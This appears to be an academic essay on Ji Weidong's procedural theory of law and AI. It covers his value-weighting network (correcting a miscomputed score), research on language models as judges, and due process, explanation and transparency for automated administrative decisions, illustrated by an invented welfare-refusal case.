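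Suppose a party asks for more time to find a witness. On an invented scale of one to ten, an adjournment scores 9 for fairness and 3 for speed, while going ahead scores 5 for fairness and 8 for speed. If fairness has a weight of 0.6 and speed 0.4, the adjournment wins by 6.6 to 6.2. With equal weights, going ahead wins by 6.5 to 6.0, so the decision on the request depends on the choice of weights.

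Ji first suggests finding the weights by counting how often judgments cite a principle and how often it appears in the media and online. The second count is hard to reconcile with his discussion of risk. He follows the American judge Stephen Breyer there in observing that people pay more attention to dramatic dangers than to larger but duller ones, and he wants professional discussion to correct this bias. Counting media mentions would bring the same bias into the weights.

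His second suggestion uses a network of six topics, here called A to F. Ji links two topics when they have a logical or rhetorical connection. The links are A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. The simplest score for a topic is its number of links, so C scores highest, with four.

A method by the sociologist Phillip Bonacich gives more credit for links to well-connected topics. It replaces each topic's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores. C has A, B, D and E as neighbours, so its new score is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. D has C, E and F, so its new score is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Ji explains that one round is not enough and that the calculation must continue until the proportions between the scores settle. He leaves out the later rounds and prints the final scores, scaled so that the highest is 1.

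| Topic | Links | After one round | One round, scaled | Final score in Ji's article | Final score, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The printed score for C is wrong. Once the proportions have settled, another round multiplies every score by the same number, λ. Try a score of 1 for each of C, D and E. A and B have only C as a neighbour, so each scores 1/λ, and F has D and E, so it scores 2/λ. The conditions for the other three topics are then

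C: λ = 1/λ + 1/λ + 1 + 1

D and E: λ = 1 + 1 + 2/λ

These are the same equation, and its positive solution is λ = 1 + √3, or about 2.73, so the three topics tie exactly. In the early rounds C alternately trails and leads D and E (8 to 9, 26 to 23, 62 to 67, then 186 to 175), but the relative gap shrinks towards zero. The printed 0.89 equals 8/9, which is C's scaled score after one round, so the final results probably include an intermediate figure by mistake.

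Ji ranks C third, behind D and E, but C actually ties for first. He is still right that the method narrows the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The error does little harm in an illustration, but in a working system it would reduce the weight of one party's argument, and that party could discover the error only by redoing the calculation.

### Does a well-connected value deserve more weight?

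Even the corrected scores do not show that C matters more than A. Ji insists that borrowing from network analysis is not far-fetched, and cites work by James Fowler and colleagues on 26,681 American judgments from 1791 to 2005. The links in that network are citations made by courts, whereas a link between two topics shows only that the person who drew the network saw a connection. That connection may be a conflict, as it often is between the presumption of innocence and the protection of society, and it would still raise both scores. A topic may also have few links because lawyers regard it as settled and seldom weigh it against anything.

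The scores also depend on how finely someone divides the list. Struck includes both the presumption of innocence and the rule that doubts favour the defendant. Splitting F into two such near-duplicates, each linked to D and E, would lower C's final score from 1 to about 0.81, although nothing about C had changed. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, published the same year as Ji's article, Liu Yanhong (2019) complained that much Chinese scholarship joined AI to law arbitrarily and forced concepts to fit. The complaint seems to apply to the topic network but not to the dialogue protocol, whose elements correspond to what parties do in court.

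Scoring values also conflicts with Ji's defence of open debate. Neo-proceduralism lets the parties argue over competing values, but a table of weights ranks those values before the debate starts. Ji hopes that a structured system will make value judgments more objective, but whoever draws the links in Ji's network still makes subjective choices. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise a similar hope among supporters of language models, who think that empirical evidence of what a legal text means can reduce judges' subjective choices.

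Ji argues that legal experts must take part in machine learning and supervise it, and that designers must leave enough room for interpretation and argument. He supports the second requirement with a Greek story about a pupil of rhetoric who owes half the fee only after winning a first case. The teacher sues for the money. If the pupil wins, the judgment cancels the debt but the contract makes it payable. If the pupil loses, the judgment makes the debt payable but the contract does not. Ji compares this to Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), and infers that law needs an open space for discussion. The comparison is loose, since a court can end the dispute by deciding it. But the story does show why a contract's terms cannot always settle what the parties owe.

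Expert supervision is the weaker part of the answer, because a defendant has no more say over weights chosen by a law professor than over those chosen by an engineer. Room for argument would help more if the parties could also dispute the weights, and Ji's protocol already has suitable moves. The software's operator could put forward each weight as a claim, with the links and counts behind it as facts, and either party could deny it. Ji does not connect the two halves of the article in this way, though doing so would remove much of the conflict with his theory.

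### What language models changed

In 2019 Ji did not think that computers could take part in such arguments. Legal dialogue systems reasoned poorly because they lacked common sense, and he saw no end to the task of building a large enough library of everyday knowledge. Without that knowledge, a program could not tell which of countless possibilities mattered, which is known as the frame problem. Its symbols also had no direct connection with the things they stood for, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Ji also thought China's judicial data were poor and inconsistent. In *热与冷*, Zuo Weimin included insufficient data and technical bottlenecks among the reasons legal AI had achieved less in Chinese courts than official enthusiasm suggested.

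The objection that computers lack common sense no longer holds. Large language models acquired everyday knowledge from ordinary text, so nobody had to finish compiling a library of it. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, mentions an American appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and found the answer helpful. In one of Posner's experiments, human judges made mistakes and disagreed about which jurisdiction's law applied to a complex case, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Philosophers can still ask whether a model understands what it writes, but people no longer need to settle that question before using one.

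These models also did not need lawyers to organise legal knowledge for them first, though Ji had expected they would. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, calls models with hand-coded legal knowledge "passé", although he built one of the best known. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that specialised legal models built on outdated general ones performed relatively poorly in tests on statutes. Modern general-purpose models did fairly well but could be weaker on tasks requiring precise legal knowledge.

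Writing a judgment is harder for language models. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from recent Brazilian examinations for judges, and even the best scored below 70 per cent. Four leading models marked the answers and agreed closely on the ranking.

The research on values is more directly relevant to Ji's article. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had somewhat affected the human judges' decisions.

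Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules. Lawyers and laypeople balanced the two. In terms of Hirata's function, the models behaved almost as if the weight on law had to be one or zero. Katz and Zamir tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the more capable models released since then may be less rigid.

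A separate difficulty concerns the reasons a model gives. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), law students and language models assessed the quality of GPT 5.4's reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, rather than its predicted decisions. A model could predict a judgment correctly and still give poor reasons for it. Posner doubts that the reasons in a model's opinion led to its decision, though he acknowledges that human judges may also conceal their real motives. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that a model can produce persuasive legal rhetoric without legal reasoning. Lei Lei (2025), in *司法人工智能时代仍有法学方法论的运用空间吗?*, goes further and argues that computation is not the same as reasoning or argument, so legal method keeps its place as long as judging remains an activity of giving reasons.

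A language model can now fill in every part of Toulmin's scheme. Ashley and his students use argument schemes as prompts for three-step exchanges, in which one side cites a case, the other distinguishes it and the first replies. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), a review that uses Toulmin's framework to organise the field, still lists handling rebuttals as they arise as a problem for future work. Ji's protocol depends on rebuttals being handled properly. If a lawyer refutes the only ground a model has given for a sentence, the proposed sentence ought to change. Katz and Zamir found that supplying precedents or requiring reasons had little effect on their models' answers, so before relying on a model, a court would need to test whether a successful rebuttal changes its output.

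## Due process, explanation and challenge for automated decisions

When a judge signs a judgment drafted by software, the procedure still includes parties, a hearing and a right of appeal, but software often restricts where someone may travel or lowers a customer's credit score without any of these. Ji took up such decisions in *Exploring the Significance of Legal Procedures in the Digital Age*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of China University of Political Science and Law*. The title recalls the 1993 essay, and the subtitle refers to algorithmic dictatorship and fair procedure in the administration of risk. In *The Transmutation of Sovereignty* (2024), he extended the argument to online platforms and large AI models.

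### The "Algorithmic Leviathan"

Ji uses the term "Algorithmic Leviathan" for a state that governs through data and code. "Leviathan" was the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state with almost unlimited power over its subjects. Ji's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Chinese authorities confined people by assigning them red codes and sending pop-up windows to their phones, which he describes as shackling them electronically.

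Companies have acquired similar powers. Alibaba's Sesame Credit score can affect whether someone rents a car, stays in a hotel or buys insurance, and the Supreme People's Court agreed to cooperate with the scheme to enforce judgments. Ji observes that such systems reveal a lot about people, who cannot see how the algorithms work, and that this again makes it unclear who is responsible. He also sees a benefit in fixing rules in software, which can protect a decision from outside interference.

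His remedy is to combine legal and technical due process, which he calls "the essence of the digital rule of law". Legal due process consists of institutions that let people argue freely and as equals, and Ji insists that a computer program cannot replace them. However, procedural law in a digital system often has no effect until somebody turns it into code. Technical due process therefore covers who writes the code, who controls the writers, and whether anyone has to justify the code in advance or correct it later.

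Ji also wants designers to build fair procedures into AI systems and to have different systems check one another. This resembles the separation of roles in the 1993 essay, but systems trained on similar data may make the same errors and so be poor at catching them in each other.

Before Ji used the idea of technical due process, the American legal scholar Danielle Citron set it out in "Technological Due Process" (2008), which Ji cites. Citron discussed public benefit systems that had stopped people's payments without notice. She proposed that agencies record how the software reached each decision, and that hearing officers explain why they relied on the software's decisions.

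Chinese scholars developed the idea further. In an article on automated administration, *自動化行政中實體性正當程序的重構*, Tang Anran (2025) quotes Su Yu's list of duties: participation throughout, disclosure of the system's principles, full notice, effective exchange, record-keeping and human review. These are much more concrete than anything in Ji's 2024 article. Ji's contribution is to connect them to a general theory of procedure and state power.

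Ji also concedes that procedures need a basic social consensus to supply their standards of value. Here he accepts much of what critics of neo-proceduralism had said about procedure and values. He hopes to find such a consensus in the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. But a compact between governments is weak evidence that the people subject to automated decisions agree with its standards.

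### What Ji asks for, and of whom

Ji's demands are clearest for courts. He addressed them to legislators in his article on judicial power, and to legal experts and system designers in his 2019 article on legal argument. In the 2024 article, he addresses states, platforms and developers, and presents technical due process largely as a series of questions. For example, he asks who can control the people who write code, but doesn't name a body that should.

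In the 2024 article, Ji objects to the black box but does not propose that the person affected should have a right to an explanation, or describe what a good one would contain. His 2019 dialogue protocol would be a useful standard because it requires grounds for each claim that the other side can challenge. However, he designed it for legal disputes and does not extend it to platforms or agencies in the 2024 article.

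Ji is also vague about how people can challenge decisions. Correcting code afterwards could help everyone it affects, but the 2024 article gives an individual no way to have one decision reconsidered, and it does not mention a human reviewer. Anyone who wants to apply his theory to a particular refusal has to work mostly from the 1993 essay, with its neutral decider, fair hearing and open outcome.

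Ji writes that the essence of technical due process is the regulation of code, but he explains in the same article that large AI models learn without humans designing the features they use. An inspector could therefore read every line of such a model's code without finding the rule that led it to refuse a loan.

*智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭*, Ji's June 2026 essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, calls for dedicated legislation on AI agents, systems that choose and use tools on their own to reach a goal. He compares a chatbot to an adviser who talks but does not act, and older software agents to helpers who carry out instructions mechanically. In his view, AI agents have changed from passive tools into actors. He also expects them to interact in ways that nobody can predict or trace back to their parts, which makes a group of agents much harder to govern than one.

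If he is right, it may be impossible to explain fully how a group of agents reached a decision. A law could still require a record of what each agent did, a named person or company to answer for it, and an official with the power to reverse the result.

### A benefit refused by software

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is the closest Chinese law comes to a general rule on automated decisions. Anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions must keep the decisions transparent and the results fair. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse to let software alone make the decision. The law applies to government bodies as well as companies.

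In an invented case, Lin, a widow with little income, applies to her county for a monthly living allowance. The county's software compares her application with other official records, finds a van registered in her name and refuses her. She sold the van two years ago, but the buyer never changed the registration.

On Ji's theory, Lin should learn about the van before the decision, while her response can still affect it. Zhang Qingbo's article on digital regulation, *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025), turns this into a requirement that automated systems be designed to tell people their procedural rights and include a point at which the agency hears them. Article 24 does not require any warning that the software is about to refuse an application. Other provisions of the law generally require an agency to tell people that it is processing their information, but Lin could know that the county checks vehicle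 records without knowing that it has found a van.

Lin next needs reasons she can answer. She would learn very little from "you do not meet the asset test", but "we found this van, and without it you would have qualified" would let her see what to dispute. Article 24 lets her demand an explanation but does not specify its contents. In *算法透明层次论*, a study of algorithmic transparency, An Jincheng (2023) criticises the provision as too general. Older law gives Lin some help, because State Council rules of 2014 already required officials to give written reasons to rejected applicants for the minimum living allowance.

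Good reasons should also identify the legal rule. In *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*, an article on the legal control of algorithms, Wang Bin (2023) warns that programmers who translate law into code add their own judgments and may rewrite the law. Suppose the regulation excludes owners of a valuable vehicle, but the programmer wrote "any vehicle". An explanation that mentioned only the van would hide this change.

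Lin must then be able to reply, the step that matters most in Ji's theory. She might say that she sold the van, or that such an old van was never valuable. The Personal Information Protection Law lets her ask the county to correct inaccurate information, which covers the sale, but it does not give her a hearing on what "valuable" means. He Haibo's study of administrative cases showed that Chinese judges have sometimes required agencies to hear people even where no statute did, but Lin could not count on this when she applied.

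Human review would satisfy Ji's theory only if the official were free to reverse the refusal. A reviewer without time, independent evidence or permission to disagree would add little. Article 24 lets Lin reject a decision made by software alone, but it does not specify who should then decide, how quickly or on what evidence. The county might also argue that the software did not act alone because an official clicked to confirm the refusal. Shi Lidong's study of automated policing, *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* (2022), found that automated equipment had come to dominate officers as well as citizens. Shi wants agencies to treat human intervention as a component of the system, equal to the data and the algorithm.

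Finally, Lin can appeal. Under Chinese administrative law, she can ask a higher authority to reconsider the refusal, and she can sue. In court, the agency generally has to prove that its decision was lawful. This is her strongest protection, and it is much older than Article 24. But Wang finds that people lack smooth remedies when algorithmic decisions exceed what the law authorises. A successful appeal could also come too late to help Lin through the months without money.

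Chinese scholars still disagree about how far such rights should extend. Liu (2026), in *The Limits of Protection for Procedural Rights in Automated Administration*, describes an urgent need to rebuild their legal protection. Lin considers the law strongest after the decision, whereas Ji's theory focuses most on what happens before it.

### Would a hearing before a machine be fair?

The county might let Lin make her reply to an AI system instead of an official. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested how fair people think such hearings are. In two experiments, a large sample of Americans read short descriptions of consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing proceedings and rated their fairness. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a person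 could understand how the judge reached it.

Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. A hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so people saw some value in speaking to a machine. Interpretable decisions also narrowed the gap. An AI judge that offered a hearing or an interpretable decision could be rated about as fair as a human judge who did not. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

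Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than their beliefs about whether the judge understood the litigant or gave the litigant a voice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis. If it is correct, the gap could shrink as people come to see AI judges as more accurate.

The findings support Ji's emphasis on hearings but give less support to any claim that only a human can hold one. They come from Americans judging the fairness of imaginary cases, and a Chinese applicant who has just lost an allowance may see things differently. They also cannot show whether a hearing improved the decision. A county could raise its fairness ratings by adding a chat window whose contents never reach the part of the system that decides, though under Ji's theory such a hearing would be only a performance.

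In a 2026 article on Chinese civil procedure, Cao argues that lawyers should prepare for advanced uses of AI judges and refine the principle that AI may only assist. The experiments suggest that public resistance may do little to prevent such uses, so any limits would have to come from the law.

### The dispute over transparency

Shen Weiwei (2019) argues in *算法透明原则的迷思* that algorithmic transparency is often unworkable and, even where it works, often unnecessary. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose in advance elements such as source code, input data and results. If an airport published the algorithm that selects passengers for extra searches, terrorists could plan around it. Google once published its search engine's ranking method, and low-quality websites used it to raise their rankings. Disclosure may also expose trade secrets or private information.

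Even complete disclosure may explain little. Most people cannot read code, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines it. A company can also bury the important parts under irrelevant material. Shen mentions Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that went unnoticed for two years in publicly available code. Publishing code also doesn't prove that an agency used it in a particular case. Shen therefore prefers accountability after the event, with transparency to support it.

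An Jincheng replies that this treats transparency only as a tool, when it also has value in itself. People who understand how a system treats them can adjust their behaviour, make rational choices and avoid becoming mere objects of someone else's calculation. Publicity can also restrain companies. When Chinese media reported that the delivery company Meituan's time estimates put dangerous pressure on its riders, the company disclosed and changed the algorithm, although it would have been difficult to hold it legally liable. This offers Lin less reassurance, because a county office has no customers to lose and the media are unlikely to report one refused allowance.

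An Jincheng also disputes the technical pessimism. Many common models are simple enough to understand directly. For the others, engineers can change one input at a time and see whether the result changes. The county could use this method to discover that Lin would have qualified without the van. Such methods explain a complex model only partly, but a person can often use a partial explanation.

Separating the publication of source code from explaining a decision to the person it affects resolves much of the disagreement. Shen's best examples are about publishing code, which An Jincheng agrees should be voluntary. The county could tell Lin about the van without helping anyone else to cheat. Shen even draws on seven principles from the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, which encourage institutions to explain particular decisions and call for ways to question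 them. Accountability after the event depends on this kind of explanation, because Lin cannot challenge a mistake she does not know about.

### Fair procedure and unjust rules

Now suppose Lin does own the van and needs it to take her disabled son to hospital. The county warns her, explains the rule, listens to her and gives the case to a careful official. The official refuses her again because the rule excludes everyone who owns a vehicle. With this better procedure, Lin learns exactly why she was refused, but she still gets nothing.

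Tang argues that this problem is typical of automated administration, where one system both sets a general rule and applies it to individuals. The main example is a lawsuit by teachers in Houston, Texas. From 2011 the school district used a private company's software to rate them by how much their pupils' test results had improved. According to Tang, 12 teachers lost their contracts over low scores, and only four received notice.

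The teachers argued that they could not check their scores, that the scores had no reasonable connection with good teaching, and that the rules were too vague. The court let the first claim proceed, drawing on an earlier case in which the government dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests they could not have independently checked because the laboratory had destroyed their samples. It rejected the second claim because the software only had to be a reasonable means to the district's goal, even if a poor one. It rejected the third because teachers knew that low scores could lead to dismissal.

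The teachers therefore had a legal claim to check the calculation, but not to have a court consider whether the district should use it at all. Tang wants specific legislation to authorise such systems, ethical review of their design, and tests of whether they bring the promised benefits.

This objection is strong against a theory that offers only hearings but weaker against Ji's, because his technical due process includes justifying the code in advance, and the vehicle rule is part of the code. Neo-proceduralism also covers how people make rules, so parents in Lin's position could have a say before the county adopted the vehicle rule. Ji offers no test for rejecting a rule that survives such a process, apart from social consensus.

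Existing law may give Lin another way to challenge the exclusion. A Chinese court that reviews an official decision may also examine certain lower-level regulatory documents on which the decision is based. If the exclusion appears in a county document, Lin could ask the court to review that document. If it exists only in the software, she would first have to persuade the court that code can count as such a document.

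Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, explain why lawyers overlook these questions. Lawyers and judges often cannot assess a black-box algorithm, so they turn a technical problem into one of due process, which they know how to handle. This makes their work easier but leaves out much of what matters. In their example, engineers can make a surveillance system accurate and transparent, but they cannot decide which street corner it should watch.

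Lawyers have a reasonable answer for many individual cases. A judge can ask the county for proof that Lin owns a van without understanding the matching software, just as a judge without medical training can hear evidence about an operation. But this answer does not cover the street-corner case or the decision to exclude vehicle owners. In Lin's case, engineers could treat the exclusion as a setting and lawyers could treat it as a matter of notice and appeal, and neither would have to defend denying an allowance to a mother who needs a van.
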